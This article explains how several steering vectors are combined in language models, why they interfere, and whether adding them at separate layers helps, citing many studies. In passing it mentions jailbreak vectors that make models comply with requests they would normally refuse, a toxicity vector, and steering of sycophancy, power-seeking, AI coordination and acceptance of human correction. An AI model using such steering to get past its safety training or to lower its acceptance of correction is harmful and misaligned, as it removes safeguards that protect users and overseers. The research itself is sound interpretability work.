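# Combining several steering vectors and applying them conditionally in language models

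## What is a steering vector, and what can be done with more than one?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a developer adds to a language model's internal activations while the model generates text, to push the output toward some behavior, such as a formal tone or a refusal. The model's weights do not change, so the old behavior returns when the developer stops adding the vector.

Most studies steer with one vector at a time, but real requests tend to be more complicated. A user may want an answer that is both formal and brief, which calls for composition, the use of several steering vectors in the same run. An operator may want a model to refuse legal questions but answer everything else. This calls for conditional steering, where the model's current activations determine whether a vector is applied.

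### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an output from it and adds that output back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

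Because the layers communicate by addition, a person can also add a vector, and the later layers will process it along with everything else. Elhage and colleagues also point out that added information persists unless a later layer removes it, and they saw hints that a few components do this. So a vector added at layer 13 will usually still be there, more or less intact, at layer 20.

### A little geometry

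To show the arithmetic in two dimensions, let the residual stream at some token be h = (3, 4) and the steering vector be v = (2, 0).

- The dot product multiplies matching entries and sums them: h · v = 3×2 + 4×0 = 6.
- The norm is the length of a vector: ‖h‖ = √(3² + 4²) = 5, and ‖v‖ = 2.
- Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both norms: 6 / (5×2) = 0.6. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles, or orthogonal) to -1 (opposite).
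- The projection of h onto v is the part of h that lies along v: (h · v / ‖v‖²) v = 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 0).

The same formulas hold in thousands of dimensions. Projection can also measure a property of the text. If v points toward formality, for example, the size of the projection roughly indicates how formal the text already is.

### Where the vector comes from

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, used optimization to find a vector that would make a small GPT-2 model reproduce a chosen sentence. This worked almost perfectly when they added the vector in the middle layers, but badly at the very bottom or top of the network. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed vectors without optimization. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two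 short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one set of activations from the other. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

A single pair of prompts is noisy, though. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead, and this difference in means has become the standard recipe:

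v = (mean of h over examples with the behavior) − (mean of h over examples without it)

Both prompts in each of their pairs contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer letter that matched the behavior and the other with the opposite letter. They recorded the activation at that letter in each prompt. Subtracting one activation from the other should cancel whatever the prompts shared and leave mostly the behavior.

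An alternative is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of data points varies most. A researcher runs it on the activations of the contrasting pairs and keeps the first component. The sign of this component is arbitrary, so the researcher has to check which way along it is "more formal". Panickssery and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods gave similar vectors.

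Papers that use the same formula can still extract vectors differently. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, average over every token of the generated responses, while Panickssery and colleagues use a single token position. Two papers' "formality vectors" may therefore be quite different. The source of the examples also matters. Many of Subbiah and colleagues' style vectors worked on short questions like those used to extract them, but lost much of their effect when the model had to summarize a document or write an email.

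### Adding it, and how hard to push

Steering replaces the residual stream h with

h′ = h + αv

at a chosen layer and a chosen set of token positions. The number α is the steering strength (papers also write c, λ or γ), and a negative α pushes away from the behavior. In the toy example, α = 0.5 moves h from (3, 4) to (4, 4). Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, and they pick the layer by trying all of them. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, layer 13 and its neighbors had the largest effect.

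In the 13-billion-parameter version, the average probability of the answer that accepts correction or modification by humans was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at α = 1 and 0.45 at α = -1. But the vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) lowered the corresponding probability from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it.

If the steering strength α is too small, the output doesn't visibly change. Subramani and colleagues steered the sentence "the desserts were very bland" toward positive sentiment. Strengths of 0.5 and 1 left it unchanged, while 1.5 made the desserts "very tasty". Steering toward negative sentiment at the same strength of 1.5 turned praise for a dish into repetitive text about bitter taste.

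In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) measured how free-form writing changes with the steering strength α. They steered summaries with a readability vector, where positive α means simpler language. Another language model then scored 250 summaries from 0 to 1 for simplicity, fluency and faithfulness to the source text.

| Strength α | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness |
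|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| -1 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Positive steering makes the summaries simpler, but the gains stop by α = 0.5. Above 1, more strength only does damage, and at 5 the summaries are less simple than with no steering. Negative steering can change the text more. At α = -1, the text is far more complex and fluency drops by 0.04. The difference is probably because the unsteered summaries were already fairly simple.

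The damage tends to come in two stages. The model first invents facts that fit the steering direction, such as happy events that are not in the source, and at higher strengths it repeats words associated with the vector. Some behaviors have almost no usable range of strengths. Braun and colleagues' toxicity vector had almost no effect on a safety-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model until α reached about 2, and by then the text was already becoming incoherent. They attribute the damage to large additions pushing activations outside the range seen in training, which is plausible. Larger models' text degraded less.

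These values of α don't carry over to other models. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) used strengths of 1 to 4 for Llama models, which often collapsed into repetition or empty output at the higher values, and 25 to 100 for Gemma models, which stayed stable even at 100. A fairer unit is the length of the added vector relative to the length of the residual stream, ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖, which is 1/5 in the toy example above. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers generated prose between calm and storm, tested ratios from 0.05 to 0.5. Steering was most effective in the middle layers at moderate to high strength, but those settings also made the prose less coherent.

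In practice, people search for a compromise between trait strength and coherence. Subbiah and colleagues try whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two candidate layers, then finer steps around the best setting. They keep the setting with the strongest trait among those that score at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. They test each setting in the coarse search on only five questions, which is a small sample. A good average can also hide large differences between inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, reviews evidence that the same vector at the same strength has a strong effect on some inputs, no effect on others and the opposite effect on a few.

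### More than one vector, and vectors with gates

The single-vector formula extends to

h′ = h + Σᵢ gᵢ(h) αᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the i-th steering vector, αᵢ is its strength, and gᵢ(h) is its gate, a number computed from the current activation h. With one term and a gate fixed at 1, the formula describes ordinary steering. Composition means the sum has more than one term. Conditional steering means at least one gate depends on h. A hard gate takes only the values 0 and 1, while a soft gate can apply a vector partially. The formula describes a single layer, but a developer can put different terms at different layers.

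The simplest reason to combine steering vectors is that people have several preferences at once. The writing benchmark that Subbiah and colleagues use gives each imaginary user four preferences. One user wants emails that are sarcastic, hyperbolic, informal and in the third person. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) combines an output language with a behavior, such as answering humorously in Polish.

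One could extract a vector for each combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Gurgurov and colleagues' nine languages and 14 behavioral settings make 126 pairs, whereas only 23 vectors would be needed if their effects simply added up. Turner and colleagues had a more speculative motive. A model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may have learned both eloquence and mathematics, but there may be no prompt that brings out both together, because nothing in the training text combined them. Adding to the activations directly might bring out both.

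The effects of steering vectors often do not simply add up. Suppose a second vector in the toy example is (-1, 1). Adding it to the steered activation (4, 4) gives (3, 5), which cancels the first vector's push. Real vectors can also partly cancel each other. *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on steering several attributes at once, reports a cosine similarity of -0.45 between its vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone.

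If a developer adds a refusal vector to every prompt, the model will refuse harmless requests as well as the ones it should refuse. Selective refusal therefore needs a gate, which applies the vector only to a chosen class of requests. The usual way to build a gate is to compare the activation with a condition vector, a second direction used only for detection. In two dimensions, the gate might equal 1 when the activation's first coordinate exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise. An activation of (3, 4) would then receive the refusal vector, while (1, 4) would stay unchanged.

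A gate can also turn off a steering vector when the text already has the target property. Braun and colleagues tested the simplest version of this. At each generated token, they projected the activation onto the line through the averages of their negative and positive examples, and skipped the vector if the activation was already past the positive average. This reduced the damage to text quality but also weakened control over the target property. Because the gate only measures position along the steering direction, it needs no separate condition vector, but it also cannot distinguish a legal question from a cooking question.

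A soft gate can adjust the steering strength more finely. Gurgurov and colleagues train one for each attribute at each layer. Its output is w · h + b, where h is the activation, and training sets the weights w and the offset b without changing the steering vector. This output replaces the separate gate and strength α with a single number that changes from token to token. When several such vectors are active, they also affect one another, because adding a vector at one layer changes the activation that every gate at the next layer uses to compute its strength.

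## Why do steering vectors interfere when they are added together?

The simplest way to combine steering vectors is same-layer addition: a developer multiplies each vector by its strength, sums the results and adds the total at one layer. Interference is any change in one vector's effect that another vector causes. It has four main causes:

- The vectors overlap in direction, so each one also pushes along or against the others.
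- The vectors have different norms, so the longest one dominates the sum.
- The total push grows with each vector, and a large push damages the text.
- The later layers are nonlinear, so two vectors together can have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects.

Overlap and unequal norms are properties of the vectors, so a developer can calculate both before steering. Nonlinearity is a property of the model. The problem of size depends on both, because the vectors and their strengths determine the size of the total push, but how large it can get before the text gets worse depends on the model.

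### Overlap in direction

Let u₁ and u₂ be steering vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, both added at strength 1. The total push is u₁ + u₂, and the part of it that lies along u₁ is

(u₁ + u₂) · u₁ = u₁ · u₁ + u₂ · u₁ = 1 + c

The push along u₂ is also 1 + c. When the vectors are orthogonal, c is 0 and each trait gets the same push as it would alone.

*ORBIT* measured the cosine similarities between steering vectors for five conversational tones at layer 14 of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Concise and expert had a similarity of -0.45, so when their vectors are added, each tone receives only 0.55 times the intended push. Casual and empathetic had a similarity of 0.46, so each receives 1.46 times the intended push.

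The concise and expert vectors probably conflict because of the prompts used to create them. The expert prompts asked for an academic tone with research citations, and the contrasting prompts asked for a novice's simple vocabulary. Academic answers with citations tend to be long, so the expert vector likely makes answers somewhat longer, while the concise vector makes them shorter.

When two steering vectors point in similar directions, adding them can push a trait past the strength that works best. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found a correlation of 0.87 between two vectors for Llama 2 Chat, one for coordinating with other AIs and one for a trait they call power. If that figure is a cosine similarity, adding the two vectors at unit length gives a push of 1.87 along each vector's direction. But the measured level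 of the power trait peaked at a strength of about 0.5 and fell beyond that. A developer who tuned the power vector alone could therefore overshoot the peak by adding the coordination vector.

The overlap also depends on the layer. In *ORBIT*'s measurements, the vectors for the same two tones could be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another, so changing the layer may just replace one conflict with another.

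### Unequal norms

Difference-in-means vectors rarely have the same length, because some pairs of averages are further apart than others. For a set of personality traits in the same Llama model, *ORBIT* found that the longest vector at layer 7 was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. The ratio was 1.4 at layer 14 and 1.6 at layer 21. Which trait had the longest vector also changed with depth.

Suppose one vector has norm 1 and the other has norm r. The push along the shorter one is now 1 + rc, and the push along the longer one is r + c. With r = 2.8 and c = -0.45, these are

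1 − 1.26 = −0.26 and 2.8 − 0.45 = 2.35

The weaker trait is pushed backward, so the user may get less of it than with no steering. This example is only illustrative, because it combines a length ratio of 2.8 from personality traits at layer 7 with a cosine of -0.45 from tones at layer 14. With a ratio of 1.4, the weaker trait would still get a push of 0.37. At this cosine, the weaker trait is pushed backward once the other vector is more than 1/0.45 ≈ 2.2 times as long.

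Some kinds of vector seem to be consistently longer than others. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) compared vectors for output language, conciseness and jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse). In every model tested, all three kinds were short in the early layers, but the language and jailbreak vectors grew much longer toward the later layers while the conciseness vectors stayed short. Without rescaling, a late-layer language vector could easily outweigh a conciseness vector when the two are added.

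Dividing each vector by its norm gives the vectors equal lengths but not equal effects. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that, across 50 behaviors, a larger difference between positive and negative activations didn't meaningfully predict better steering. So the developer still has to find each strength by trial and error. If the vectors overlap, changing one strength also changes how strongly the model is steered on every other trait.

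### The size of the total push

A developer could compensate for cancellation by raising the strengths. To restore a push of 1 along both unit vectors, the strengths α₁ and α₂ must satisfy

α₁ + cα₂ = 1
cα₁ + α₂ = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (1 − c)(α₁ − α₂) = 0, so the two strengths are equal (unless the vectors are identical), and each is 1/(1 + c). The sum u₁ + u₂ has norm √(2 + 2c), so the norm of the corrected push is

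√(2 + 2c) / (1 + c) = √(2/(1 + c))

| Cosine c | Push along each trait at strength 1 | Total norm at strength 1 | Strength needed for a push of 1 | Total norm after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.45 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.46 | 1.46 | 1.71 | 0.68 | 1.17 |

To push each trait as far as an orthogonal pair would, the concise and expert vectors need a sum that is about 35% longer. Correcting the cancellation therefore disturbs the model's activations more. The required length grows without limit as the cosine similarity c approaches -1, which makes sense because no steering strength will make a text both formal and informal.

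Gurgurov and colleagues use a related measure of cancellation called the interference ratio, which is the norm of the combined vector divided by the sum of the individual strengths. For two unit vectors at equal positive strengths, this equals √((1 + c)/2), or 0.52 for the concise-expert pair. They interpret values closer to 1 as less cancellation. However, an orthogonal pair has a ratio of 0.71 even though nothing cancels, so a ratio below 1 doesn't necessarily indicate conflict.

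Even orthogonal vectors, which need no correction, add up to a larger push. The sum of K orthogonal unit vectors has norm √K, so three of them give √3 ≈ 1.73. The earlier evidence that strong steering ruins text came from single vectors, but *ORBIT* found the same for sums. It added pairs of personality vectors to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at several multiples of a reference strength. Coherence averaged 90 out of 100 at half the reference strength, 46 at full strength and 6 at double. The average trait score never rose above 2.2 out of 10, barely more than at zero strength, so for these traits the text became incoherent before the steering worked.

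### Why orthogonal vectors can still interfere

Now suppose that the vectors are orthogonal, equally long and fairly short. They can still interfere, because a behavior is the result of everything the later layers do with the steered activation. Let f(h) be the amount of some behavior in the output when the activation at the steering layer is h, and let a and b be two pushes. Their effects add up if

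f(h + a + b) − f(h) = [f(h + a) − f(h)] + [f(h + b) − f(h)]

This always holds when f is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) proves the corresponding result for any number of pushes. But many operations in a transformer are not affine.

Steering vectors can interfere when a component of the model has a threshold. For example, suppose a component outputs max(0, x + y − 1), where x and y are two entries of the activation, both starting at 0. Adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) alone leaves the output at 0, but adding both raises it to 1. Each vector therefore has an effect only when the other is present, even though the two are orthogonal. Saturation causes the opposite problem. If the output is min(1, x + y), either vector alone raises it to 1, and adding the other has no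 further effect.

Another is normalization. Most transformers rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer's computations. Suppose the activation has length 4 and a steering vector adds a push of 3 at right angles to it. The new length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so after rescaling the steering vector contributes 3/5 = 0.6 of the length. If a second vector adds a push of 12 at right angles to both, the length becomes 13 and the first vector's contribution drops to 3/13 ≈ 0.23. The second vector has weakened the first by more than half, with a cosine similarity of exactly 0. (The numbers are exaggerated to keep the arithmetic simple.)

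*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes another problem that arises when vectors act at different layers. Researchers extract each vector from unsteered activations, but steering at an earlier layer shifts the activations at later layers. A vector extracted for one of those later layers may then no longer point toward its trait. This mechanism is plausible, but how much it matters depends on how far the activations shift.

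### Do the effects add up in practice?

If the later layers were affine, overlap and unequal norms would still cause problems, but the vectors' separate effects would add exactly. Tests of additivity therefore isolate the problems caused by nonlinearity in those layers.

Ma and colleagues ran the most direct test, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break an activation down into a small number of active features, each with its own direction. They changed many combinations of features and fitted an additive model, which gives each feature one fixed effect and sums them. They then calculated how much of the variation in behavior the additive model failed to explain on combinations it had not seen. A value of 0 means the effects add up perfectly.

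One set of experiments removed features that were already active, using simple behaviors such as copying and subject-verb agreement. For each prompt, the experiments removed 384 random subsets of the 16 most active features, with 256 used to fit the additive model and 128 to test it. The additive model's ranking of the subsets had an average correlation of 0.98 with the true ranking across 18 pairings of language model and behavior.

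For steering, by contrast, the additive model left 64% of the variation unexplained across 1,024 combinations of 16 directions in Llama-3.1 8B. The combinations were measured on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Adding a term for every pair of directions reduced the unexplained variation to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78. Some of the remaining 39% may be fitting error, and some may come from interactions among three or more directions.

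The effects of removing features are nearly additive and those of steering are not, probably because removal keeps the activation closer to those the model normally produces, and most functions are roughly affine over a small enough range. One of Ma and colleagues' checks supports this explanation, since the effects became more additive when they halved the features instead of removing them. The steering result may not carry over to tones or personality traits, because the directions were individual features and the test was an exam.

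*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) comes closer to separating nonlinearity from the other causes. It added three features with negligible overlap (pairwise cosine similarities between 0.025 and 0.040) and compared the sum with a single feature and with random directions, all at the same total norm. A text-diversity score, which falls as the output collapses into repetition, was 0.42 for the sum, 0.79 for the single feature and 0.94 for the random directions. Neither overlap nor norm can explain that gap. Subtracting the three features also made the output collapse, but in that case the combination's larger norm accounted for the difference from a single feature. The experiment was small, with six prompts and eight samples per prompt, and the random directions were tested on different prompts.

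However, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *PERSONA* that personality vectors can be added and subtracted with predictable results. They kept an "outgoing" vector at strength 1 and varied a "compassionate" vector from -1 to 2. Extraversion never moved by more than 1.2 points out of 100, while agreeableness changed by -5.7 to +7.4 points. They conclude that the two vectors are causally independent.

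Their own single-vector results cast some doubt on this. Without the outgoing vector, a compassionate vector at strength -1 lowered the score by 19 points, from 90.8 to 71.8. With the outgoing vector active, the same change lowered it by less than 6 points, from 91.0 to 85.3. At strength +1 the effects do match (5.1 points alone and 5.2 in combination), but scores above 90 leave little room for a difference. The figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the starting scores are almost identical, and noise is unlikely to explain a 13-point gap when the reported margins of error are below 2.

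Ogasawara and colleagues' results can be used to check whether the effects of steering vectors add, although the study was not designed to test this. They steered Llama 2 Chat toward less sycophancy and more warmth, a combination one might want in a model used for therapy. The "if additive" column below is the unsteered score plus the change each vector produced on its own.

| Trait | No steering | Less sycophancy only | More warmth only | Both, if additive | Both, measured |
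|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 85.0 | 46.0 | 84.5 | 45.5 | 51.5 |
| Warmth | 61.5 | 26.5 | 66.0 | 31.0 | 30.0 |

Sycophancy ends up 6 points higher than the separate effects predict. Even when effects add up as predicted, the result can be bad. Warmth is within 1 point of the prediction, but the developer wanted more warmth and got half as much as before, because the sycophancy vector lowered it by 35 points and the warmth vector raised it by only 4.5.

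Models can also combine influences non-additively without steering. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how cues about a user, such as race and gender, change a model's behavior. When a prompt contained two cues, the shift was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the shifts from each cue alone. The cues were in the text, so this result is only indirect evidence about steering vectors.

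### What cosine similarity cannot predict

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, the language and jailbreak vectors were almost orthogonal and worked well together, while the language and conciseness vectors overlapped more and combined less reliably. The paper conjectures, roughly, that cosine similarity predicts how well two vectors combine, which would give developers a convenient check. But the pattern comes from a handful of combinations, and larger measurements support it less.

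In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues steered one behavior at a time and used another language model to score the output for 67 behaviors. They did this for about 50 steering vectors in each of three models. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a significant side effect. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best of several modified versions explained 23%.

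Cosine similarity cannot fully predict the side effects of steering vectors, partly because it gives a single number for each pair, while the side effects often depend on which vector is applied. In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this.

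The deeper problem is that cosine similarity compares two vectors at the layer where the developer adds them, whereas the behavior depends on what later layers make of them. Ong and colleagues approximate this with a matrix W, which they fit on unsteered text to predict activations four to five layers further on. They also train a probe r_B for each behavior B, a direction at the later layer that indicates how much of B is present. The predicted effect of steering vector v_A on behavior B is then

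r_B · (W v_A)

This value can be far from zero even if the steering vectors for A and B are orthogonal. It also changes when A and B swap places, so it can capture asymmetric effects. For steering vectors not used to fit the method, the predictions had rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured side effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. However, repeating the measurements on different prompts gave correlations of 0.83 to 0.91, so most of the reproducible pattern remains unexplained. Because W is linear, the method predicts that the effects of several vectors add up, so it cannot forecast the nonadditive interactions that Ma and colleagues measured.

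Adding two vectors may also fail to produce the right vector for the combined traits. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) extracted a single joint vector for each of twelve pairs of personality functions and compared it with the two separate vectors. The separate vectors explained more of the joint vector than unrelated vectors could, but a substantial part of it lay outside the plane they span, so adding them at any strengths will miss that part.

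Finally, steering can't strengthen some traits much because the model already shows them. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) audited 53 persona traits in two models and found that the result of steering two traits together depends on whether each is already natural to the model or responds readily to steering. In one of the models, steering raised the score for hyperbole by 42 points on average but slightly lowered the score for respectfulness, which the model already showed by default. A developer who combines respectfulness with another trait and sees no gain in respectfulness may blame interference, even though the vector would not have raised it on its own.

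## Does adding each vector at a different layer reduce interference?

Layer splitting means adding each steering vector at a different layer in the same run. For example, a developer can add a formality vector at layer 11 and a brevity vector at layer 15, instead of adding their sum at layer 15. This often controls several behaviors better than a single merged vector does, but it's less clear that reduced interference is the reason, because moving a vector to another layer changes several things at once, and most published comparisons also change the steering strengths.

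### What splitting changes

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes out what happens to a steering vector after a developer adds it. The final activation is the activation at the steering layer, plus αv, plus the outputs of all later layers. The same argument for two vectors gives

h_final = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + (sum of later layers' outputs)

where h is the unsteered activation at the layer where the first vector enters. This formula holds whether the vectors enter at the same layer or at different ones, so splitting doesn't remove overlap. If the layers in between add nothing along either direction, the concise and expert tones from the previous section, with their cosine similarity of -0.45, still get only 0.55 times the intended push from layer 15 onward.

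The last term differs because each layer's output depends on the activation it receives. With splitting, the layers between 11 and 15 process the first vector alone, at its full push of 1. A component with a threshold in those layers cannot combine the two vectors, because the second hasn't been added yet. But in a 32-layer model, about half the layers come after layer 15 and process both vectors together.

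Adding vectors at different layers also lets each one enter where it works best. Output language, for example, seems to depend heavily on very early layers. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) steered a Qwen2.5 model toward a chosen language at every layer, then skipped steering at one layer at a time. Skipping layer 1 or 2 reduced control over the language most, and skipping one of layers 22 to 27 also reduced it more than skipping a middle layer. If a tone vector works best in the middle of the network, adding it at the same layer as the language vector would put at least one of them at a layer where it works less well.

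Moving a vector to a different layer usually changes the vector itself, because developers usually extract a vector from the layer where they add it. A formality vector from layer 11 can point in a different direction from one from layer 15. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate vector at each layer to improve a model's reasoning, then measured how adding one of them shifted the activations at later layers. Within a few layers, the shift was nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained for those layers, although they all served the same purpose. Nobody seems to have measured whether tone vectors behave similarly. If they do, a concise vector from layer 11 may overlap little with an expert vector from layer 15, even when the two layer-15 versions conflict. Splitting them across layers would then reduce overlap after all, because it replaces one of the vectors with a different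 one.

Finally, moving a vector to a deeper layer without changing its strength α weakens it relative to the rest of the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the length of the residual stream grows rapidly across the layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which makes it harder for later additions to change its direction. If the activation has length 10 at one layer and 20 at a later one, an added vector of length 2 is a fifth of the first and a tenth of the second.

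### Do later layers remove an earlier vector?

Overlap would matter less if the first vector took effect and the layers in between then erased it before the second was added. Some research suggests that transformers partly undo changes to their activations. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) disabled individual layers and found that later layers compensated. This compensation was strongest in the middle of the network. At one layer, it explained 92% of the variation in how the network's outputs changed.

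Steering adds something to the model rather than removing something, as that experiment did. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to additions. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral, each layer's output had an average cosine similarity of about -0.2 with the previous layer's output. If the two outputs were vectors of equal length, the second would cancel about a fifth of the first. When the researchers scaled up one layer's output, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. The outputs of layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

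Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as a filter, in which each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. They suggest that this helps explain why steering often needs very large strengths. But *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) found that a layer damps the previous layer's output at a token less than it damps output the previous layer produced at a different token. A filter for unsuitable content should respond most to what the previous layer has just written, so a less selective, general damping seems more likely. The study traces much of the damping to switched-off neurons, whose activation function returns slightly negative values instead of exactly zero. General damping would probably shrink a steering vector too, whatever its direction.

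Damping would help one vector at the expense of the other. Suppose the first vector has shrunk to 0.7 of its length by the time the second enters at full length, and their cosine similarity is still -0.45. The pushes at that point are

first trait: 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25
second trait: 1 − 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.685

With same-layer addition, both would be 0.55. Using different layers strengthens the later trait slightly and reduces the earlier trait's push by more than half, but the layers in between receive the first vector without interference from the second. Whether this makes up for the loss depends on how much of the behavior those layers determine.

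Measurements differ on how quickly a steering vector fades. *Stories in Space* (2026) added a happiness direction at a single layer, and its effect disappeared after a few layers. The effect reached the output only when the steering covered a range of layers. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, also found that later layers weaken an added vector. They added a concept vector to one of ten sentences in a prompt and asked Llama-3.1-8B which sentence they had changed. The model answered correctly up to 88% of the time when they added the vector in the first few layers, but did no better than chance when they added it beyond layer 8. They attribute this to the model needing several layers to use the signal before it fades.

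In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran a more direct test by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting the same vector at a later one. If the layers in between had already turned the vector into a lasting change, the steering effect should have survived the subtraction. They tested seven vectors in each of two models, Qwen and Llama, on simple word tasks such as translation or putting a verb into the past tense. In their main experiments, they added the vectors at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector eliminated the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network, at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama.

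So a vector added at layer 7 or 8 apparently had to stay in the residual stream for at least ten more layers to have its effect. This counts against the idea that spacing vectors a few layers apart lets the model finish processing one before the next is added.

There are two reasons for caution, though. If the later layers had already damped part of the vector, subtracting all of it would push the activation past its starting point and could also cancel some of the lasting change. Shih and colleagues also used very large vectors, which in the two settings they examined most closely were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations with and without the task.

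### Five behaviors in Llama 2

The idea of reducing interference by adding each vector at a different layer goes back to *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024). They steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on five behaviors: myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), wealth-seeking, sycophancy about politics, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. For each behavior, they had about 1,000 questions with two possible answers, one of which matched the behavior. They used 500 to compute a difference-in-means vector, 200 to tune it and the rest to test it. They scored the model by the share of its answers that matched the behavior.

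Applied one at a time at layer 15, the vectors could raise or lower every behavior except sycophancy, which hardly changed. The researchers then combined all five vectors at that layer in eight ways, by summing or averaging them, with or without weighting each by its best individual strength, and then adding or subtracting the result.

Merging the vectors mostly failed. Only myopia still showed a substantial effect in the intended direction, and even there, subtracting the weighted sum made the model more myopic instead of less. None of the merged vectors had much effect on wealth-seeking. For opposition to immigration, adding the merged vector generally lowered the score and subtracting it raised the score, the opposite of the intended effect. In some cases the model gave almost the same answer to every question.

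To test layer splitting, they added the vectors for myopia at layer 11, wealth-seeking at 12, sycophancy at 13, agreeableness at 14 and opposition to immigration at 15, all with the same strength. Myopia and wealth-seeking now responded about as well as they did to their own vectors alone. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded more weakly and less reliably. Steering on immigration worked only at small strengths, and small strengths moved agreeableness in the wrong direction. Sycophancy didn't respond, which is expected because its vector had also failed alone.

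The researchers also checked for general damage by measuring how often the model correctly predicted the next token in ordinary text and code. At strengths of 1 and -1, splitting the vectors across layers lowered this accuracy by only a couple of percentage points.

The researchers had expected vectors at neighboring layers to disrupt each other, but concluded that this matters less than the change in direction from merging vectors. The result is encouraging, but the two methods also gave the vectors very different strengths. The table shows the strength they used for each vector.

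| Method | Strength on each vector |
|---|---|
| Each vector alone at layer 15 | 0.5 to 2, tuned separately |
| Average | 0.2 |
| Weighted average | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Sum | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 0.5 to 2 |
| Layer splitting | any value from -2 to 2, the same for all five |

Averaging five vectors divides each one's strength by five, so a weak effect from the two averages is little evidence of interference. The fairest comparison is between the plain sum and layer splitting at a strength of 1, since both apply every vector at full length. The plain sum had smaller effects than the individual vectors, which is some evidence for splitting. But the researchers tried splitting at 81 strengths and each merged vector at only one, so they were much more likely to find a setting that worked for splitting.

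The shared strength may also explain why splitting the vectors across layers worked better for some behaviors than for others. When each vector was added alone at layer 15, the best strengths were 2 and -1 for myopia but 1 and -0.5 for opposition to immigration. A strength that suits myopia could easily be too large for opposition to immigration. Van der Weij and colleagues expected separate strengths to improve the results.

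The order of the layers may also have mattered. The vectors for the two behaviors that kept their full effect were added first, at layers 11 and 12. The vectors for the two unstable behaviors were added last, where the earlier steering may have made them less accurate. Reversing the order would have tested this, but the experiment used only one order.

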